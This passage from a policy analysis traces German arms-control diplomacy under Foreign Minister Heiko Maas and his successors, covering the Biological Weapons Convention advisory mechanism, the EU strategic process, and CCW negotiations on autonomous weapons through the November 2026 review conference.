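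A working group open to all members has discussed the convention's future since 2023 and began negotiating a text in 2025. The Friedensgutachten finds fairly broad agreement among most states on the advisory mechanism, or at least willingness to compromise. It also describes the Russian delegation's tactics as destructive and consensus in the group as doubtful. In August 2026 the negotiators made progress on practical details such as how often the mechanism would report, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). With five days of negotiations left, they remained divided over how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and knowledge.

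The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and technology. He urged them to agree on their recommendations that week. Even if they agree, the 2027 review conference still has to adopt the recommendations, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* notes. Maas's proposal for a purely advisory body will therefore take at least eight years to be adopted.

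### The second conference and the EU process

The Foreign Office held the follow-up conference on 6 November 2020, partly online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Maas spoke from quarantine at home after contact with an infected person. More than 1,000 people took part, over twice as many as in 2019, although joining online was much easier than travelling to Berlin.

Four workshops preceded the main event. Graef and Kütt's *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office* describes the one they organised for the IFSH, on how new technology could help arms control. Commercial satellite images can show whether a state is keeping an agreement, volunteers can help sift the data, and inspectors from rival countries may find it easier to trust software whose code they can all read. This was a useful addition because Maas's speeches had treated new technology almost entirely as a threat.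 The idea was still current in 2026, when the Friedensgutachten suggested that Germany hold a workshop on AI in verification.

In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* (2020), he listed four successes:

- The second conference had brought together 1,000 experts.
- The Missile Dialogue Initiative had become a forum for experts and decision-makers.
- Germany had contributed to the guiding principles on autonomous weapons.
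- Germany and its European partners had established the EU cyber sanctions regime.

The list is accurate but shows fairly little progress. The first two items are meetings that the Foreign Office organised or supported, the guiding principles are not binding, and the sanctions regime was a joint European project that had begun before Maas's first conference. He left out the advisory body on biological weapons. He also did not mention biotechnology, even though he opened and closed the speech with the pandemic.

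Maas and the foreign ministers of the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden made a new proposal for an EU "strategic process" on the responsible military use of new technologies. The process could assess how EU policies contribute to security, and Maas hoped for a common European understanding of future conflict. He argued that the EU's armed forces, industry and experience with regulation would allow it to shape international standards.

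The government's disarmament report, which the Foreign Office sent to the Bundestag the following April, made the process sound more advanced than Maas had in his speech. According to the report, Maas and his four colleagues had "initiated" the process, and its purpose was to develop new arms control instruments for new military technologies. In the speech, Maas had only suggested it as a first step, and had spoken of assessing policies and shaping norms.

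The proposal partly met Mölling and Schütz's demand that Germany consult its allies first, since Maas was now starting with European partners, though only a small group of them. France was again missing. It was the EU's only nuclear power after Britain's departure, and EU foreign and security policy generally needs unanimity, so the five ministers could open a discussion but could not set a European standard without France.

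## Autonomous weapons in Geneva and in the Bundestag

Six months after the first Berlin conference, Maas had a political declaration on autonomous weapons, though from a meeting in New York rather than from the CCW. On 26 September 2019, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly, he and the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, convened the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of governments that France and Germany had launched to defend a "rules-based international order". Autonomous weapons were one of six topics, along with climate change and girls' education.

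More than 50 foreign ministers attended, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, but the number who signed is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) reports that dozens of ministers endorsed the declaration, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots later counted "at least 16" co-signatories. The larger figure may include ministers who attended without signing.

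Richard Moyes reprints the short declaration in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons. The ministers ask states to pay attention to the "possible challenges" of future weapons with autonomous functions and to help the Geneva experts develop a "normative and operational framework". They also ask states to promote eleven guiding principles attached to the text, but do not mention a ban. They want the production, use and transfer of such weapons to rest on international law and "state-control", where one would have expected human control.

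### Eleven principles, ten of them from 2018

The ministers had not written the principles. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had settled on them at its 2019 meetings, and the member states adopted them on 15 November. The most important are these:

- International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including lethal autonomous ones.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
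- The interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. How much interaction this takes depends on the situation and the weapon.
- States must check whether a new weapon would break international law.

Other principles cover accountability within a chain of command, hacking, terrorists, and risk assessment. States also agreed that the new technology might help armies obey the law, that rules should not hold back civilian uses, and that nobody should describe the machines as if they were human. In the last principle, they called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

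Ten of the eleven principles are older than Maas's UN speech of 28 September 2018. They appear in almost identical words, as "possible guiding principles", in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), and that session ended on 31 August. The United Nations' *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles* (2018) shows that the secretary-general had welcomed them by 3 September. In 2019 the experts dropped the word "possible" and added the principle on interaction between people and machines, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. German diplomats took part in the 2018 session, when Maas was already their minister, but they were pursuing the Franco-German plan of 2017.

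The German Federal Foreign Office said the principles contained many proposals from a Franco-German draft declaration of 2018. No such draft was available as of early March 2019, according to Dahlmann and Dickow, so the ministry may have meant the joint paper and statements. In any case, the overlap is limited. The United Nations report describes the proposal for a declaration as covering human control, human accountability, transparency and a review of technology. The eleven principles clearly include accountability but not transparency, and they mention human control only in the phrase "human command and control".

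### The "red lines"

On the day the CCW adopted the principles, Maas said that states had for the first time reached broad consensus on "red lines". In a background note, his ministry called the principles "the first politically binding regulations".

None of the eleven principles sets a red line, because none prohibits states from building or using a particular weapon. States used their firmest wording, "must", for human responsibility and legal reviews, but the duty to review new weapons dates from the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The advocacy group Article 36 points out that no state in the talks had ever claimed that humanitarian law did not apply.

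The principle on responsibility is the best candidate for a red line. It rules out blaming the machine, but it still lets an army leave the choice of target to the machine, since a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that he cannot steer or recall after launch. Article 36 sees a related danger, that an officer may be formally accountable for an attack without having had reasonable control over it.

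Human control would have been closer to a red line, and Maas had put it first among his proposals in Berlin that March. Most states in Geneva used the term. The United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing the standalone phrase "human control" from the experts' 2019 report, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record. Brazil and others objected. The states could still agree on the new principle on "human–machine interaction".

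The description "politically binding" is also doubtful. The states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and meant them to guide the group's further work. Dahlmann and Dickow report that by the end of 2018 the United States had also opposed any political declaration in the CCW because it would be politically binding. The United States is unlikely to have thought it was accepting such a declaration a year later.

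In the same statement, Maas admitted that Germany was far from its objective and, more fairly, called the principles a foundation. Article 36 suspected a more tactical motive for the New York meeting. France and Germany could attach existing principles to a declaration and say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although the content had not changed.

### A treaty without the military powers

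Campaigners saw some value in the declaration but wanted a treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who also coordinated the campaign against killer robots, called it another step towards an inevitable treaty, but said that ministers who were serious should open negotiations on one. The campaign was blunter in the title of its own press release, *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). A year later, in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2020) published, the campaign granted that political declarations have merit but called them insufficient for killer robots. In the Bundestag, the Greens and the Left also wanted a treaty. The critics complained that Germany spoke of a ban at home but pursued a non-binding text abroad.

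The critics had two precedents for taking the issue outside the CCW if it stayed blocked. The treaty on anti-personnel mines had been in force since 1999, and the one on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, since 2010. Germany was one of the states that led the way on mines, according to IMI (2019), a German anti-militarist research group, and the critics wanted it to do the same on autonomous weapons.

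The usual objection to a treaty without the military powers is that it would not bind the states that matter, although Dahlmann and Dickow thought it could still influence norms. Supporters of the German approach added that soft law can lead to hard law, because states that have agreed on principles find it easier to agree on rules.

The cluster munitions treaty provides evidence for both sides, because the stigma it created had some effect but was weakest in a large war, when it was most needed. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016 and cited the political climate, so the treaty seems to have influenced a country outside it. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both countries used cluster munitions, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania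 left the treaty in 2025.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case for a ban than cluster munitions. Unexploded bomblets had been killing civilians for decades, so campaigners against cluster munitions could point to victims. Inspectors would also have a harder task, because permitted and prohibited versions of an autonomous weapon may differ only by a software setting. An army that gives up autonomy may also fear reacting more slowly than its enemy in every kind of fighting, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving up one type of bomb.

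But Russia's absence was a weak reason for Germany in particular to avoid a treaty. Berlin would have lost nothing by accepting its own narrow ban without Russia. The objection has force only against a wider treaty that covers weapons the Bundeswehr might want, so the dispute over method was partly a dispute over which weapons to ban. *Code and Conflict*, published later by the FES, the foundation close to Maas's party, argued for going ahead because legal rules would reduce the risks and protect civilians better even if some states stayed out.

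### What counts as human control

Any of these texts, binding or not, would depend on the meaning of "human control". In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow urged the German government to define the term. They write that "meaningful human control", the version many states in Geneva favoured, requires the operator to know enough about the situation in which the weapon is used. While the weapon is selecting and attacking targets, the operator must also be able to judge realistically what it will do and what will follow, and to change this if necessary.

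Germany's category, weapons wholly outside human control, is much narrower. An officer might, for example, send a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and attack anything that looks like a tank, with nobody approving the individual attacks. The drone is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, and it probably fails the test of meaningful human control because the officer cannot know what it will find. But he chose the place, the time and the type of target, so the drone is hardly outside human control, and a ban limited to Germany's category would leave it legal.

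In 2021 France presented a definition in Geneva that separates fully from partially autonomous weapons, and Germany supported it, according to SWP (2022). Under this definition, a fully autonomous weapon acts without any human supervision or link to a chain of command, setting its own goals or rewriting its mission. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and it is difficult to think of any weapon that a ban based on this definition would cover. China's definition is similar and covers only systems that can change or extend a strategic mission by themselves.

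A broad definition would cover air defence systems such as Patriot, and most CCW members, including Germany, did not want that. Dahlmann and Dickow discuss a cut-off date that would exempt older systems from a ban, but a software update could then make an exempt system more autonomous. They also suggest looking at a weapon's range, speed, operating time and armament, which seems more promising than arguing about degrees of autonomy. A limit on how long and how far a weapon may search without new instructions would at least give commanders a definite rule to follow, even if outsiders could not easily verify compliance.

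### The Bundestag and the Defence Ministry

The full Bundestag did not deal with autonomous weapons until the end of 2018, Dahlmann and Dickow write, when it was prompted by the EU's plans for a defence fund. The European Parliament wanted a list of technologies that the fund could not pay for. A first version of the rules excluded autonomous weapons, but a later one, reflecting member states' wishes, did not. The Greens proposed that the German government work to restore the exclusion. The Bundestag sent the proposal to its committees and rejected it in January 2019.

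By March 2019, EU negotiators had nevertheless restored the exclusion, agreeing that the European Defence Fund would not support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack, in strikes against people. This became EU law in 2021. The rule covers only EU funding, so member states may still develop such weapons with their own money, but it is binding and more exact than anything in the German coalition agreements.

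The vote was awkward for the Social Democrats. Their parliamentary group had called for a binding prohibition treaty in August 2018, but the coalition agreement obliged them to vote with the CDU and CSU, which made it difficult to support opposition motions, even ones close to their own policy.

According to Dahlmann and Dickow, the German armed forces welcomed remotely controlled armed drones but tended to dislike the idea of soldiers losing control, and doubted that "combat robots" would be good enough. Their plans nevertheless already included more automated and partly autonomous systems. The Defence Ministry's 2016 White Paper, its main strategy document, did not mention military robotics.

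The parties argued more about armed drones than about autonomous weapons. In December 2020 the SPD leadership refused to approve weapons for the Bundeswehr's Heron TP drones, which the CDU-led Defence Ministry wanted, and said that the public debate had been too narrow. The ban Maas sought would not have covered these weapons, because a pilot on the ground would have fired them. Still, the dispute shows that Maas's party was more cautious about military technology than its coalition partner and could stop a purchase.

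### German policy after Maas

In their coalition agreement of November 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely" removed from human control and promised to pursue their international *Ächtung* actively. The 2018 agreement had not contained the word "completely", so the wording on which weapons to outlaw became, if anything, narrower, even though the Greens had criticised the old policy in opposition and now took over the Foreign Office. The parties also agreed to allow armed drones.

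Maas left office on 8 December, five days before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva. In 2019 the member states had agreed to draft a normative framework by this conference, and the German Federal Foreign Office had presented this agreement as part of the success. The conference produced no framework and told the experts to continue and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022).

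Three months later Russia, which had just launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, boycotted a round of the talks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in July, the SWP researchers Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) compared the new government's promise to the labour of Sisyphus. Some delegates were admitting in private that the talks might have failed, and the researchers advised considering other forums.

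Germany stayed with the CCW but changed what it asked for there. The distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons became the basis of a "two-tier" approach, in which states prohibit some systems and regulate the design and use of others. This partly solves the problem of definition, because if the ban covers almost nothing, the rules for other systems matter most, and those rules would cover the drone in the example above.

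Governments found it easier to agree in the UN General Assembly, where decisions need only a majority. On 1 November 2023 an Assembly committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports. Germany and the United States both voted in favour. The resolution mainly expressed concern and was not binding.

In November 2025, 42 CCW members, among them Germany, France and Pakistan, declared in the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025) that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". They backed the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American term with the one the Americans had removed in 2019. This was a real change from 2018, when Berlin and Paris wanted to negotiate only a political declaration. But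 the members still referred to "an instrument" without saying that it must be legally binding.

In the spring of 2026, the government explained its policy to parliament again in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the Defence Ministry's reply to questions from the far-right AfD. The CDU and CSU were by then governing with the SPD again. The government said it rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and sought an international ban on them. It also wanted international rules for systems with autonomous functions.

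The government's tone on equipment had changed since 2018, and it now called AI-supported weapons necessary for the armed forces to be able to defend the country. The AfD had mentioned a recently announced purchase of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. When asked whether large purchases of such weapons by NATO states might start an arms race, the government replied that credible deterrence was essential, including with AI-supported loitering munitions. This does not contradict the ban that Germany wants, which leaves out many AI-supported weapons.

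In its reply, the government did not define human control. The AfD had asked about swarms of drones too large for people to control in any significant way. The government said it saw no danger because the Bundeswehr always obeys the law. Germany had welcomed the principle that people remain responsible, but when asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government said this could only be judged case by case.

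### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The experts had given it a set of elements for an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Rohrbach's *Maschine am Abzug* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates had weakened that text considerably in the experts' last round of talks. The text lost its references to ethical standards and human rights, and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. This counts against the idea that soft law gradually hardens, since seven years after the guiding principles the two governments were attacking wording that had seemed settled for years.

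Most states now supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 such states halfway through the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. Germany was not among them. It joined France in backing the two-tier model, which would ban only weapons "completely outside human control", according to Fersen's *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (2026), which relies on a report in the *Tagesspiegel*. In the General Assembly, according to the same account, 163 states supported the call for an agreement from Geneva, but the United States now opposed it along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

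The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it was weakened over the last two days. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. That phrase expressed the two-tier approach that Germany had supported, so the final mandate does not contain that approach.

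The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that promotes international law, thinks that states serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere. Thöni has a small point, because in 2021 the experts were only asked to elaborate "possible measures". But Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol again in 2028. States that want a treaty sooner would have to negotiate it outside the CCW, and in the paper it signed in 2025, Germany promised negotiations only within the CCW.
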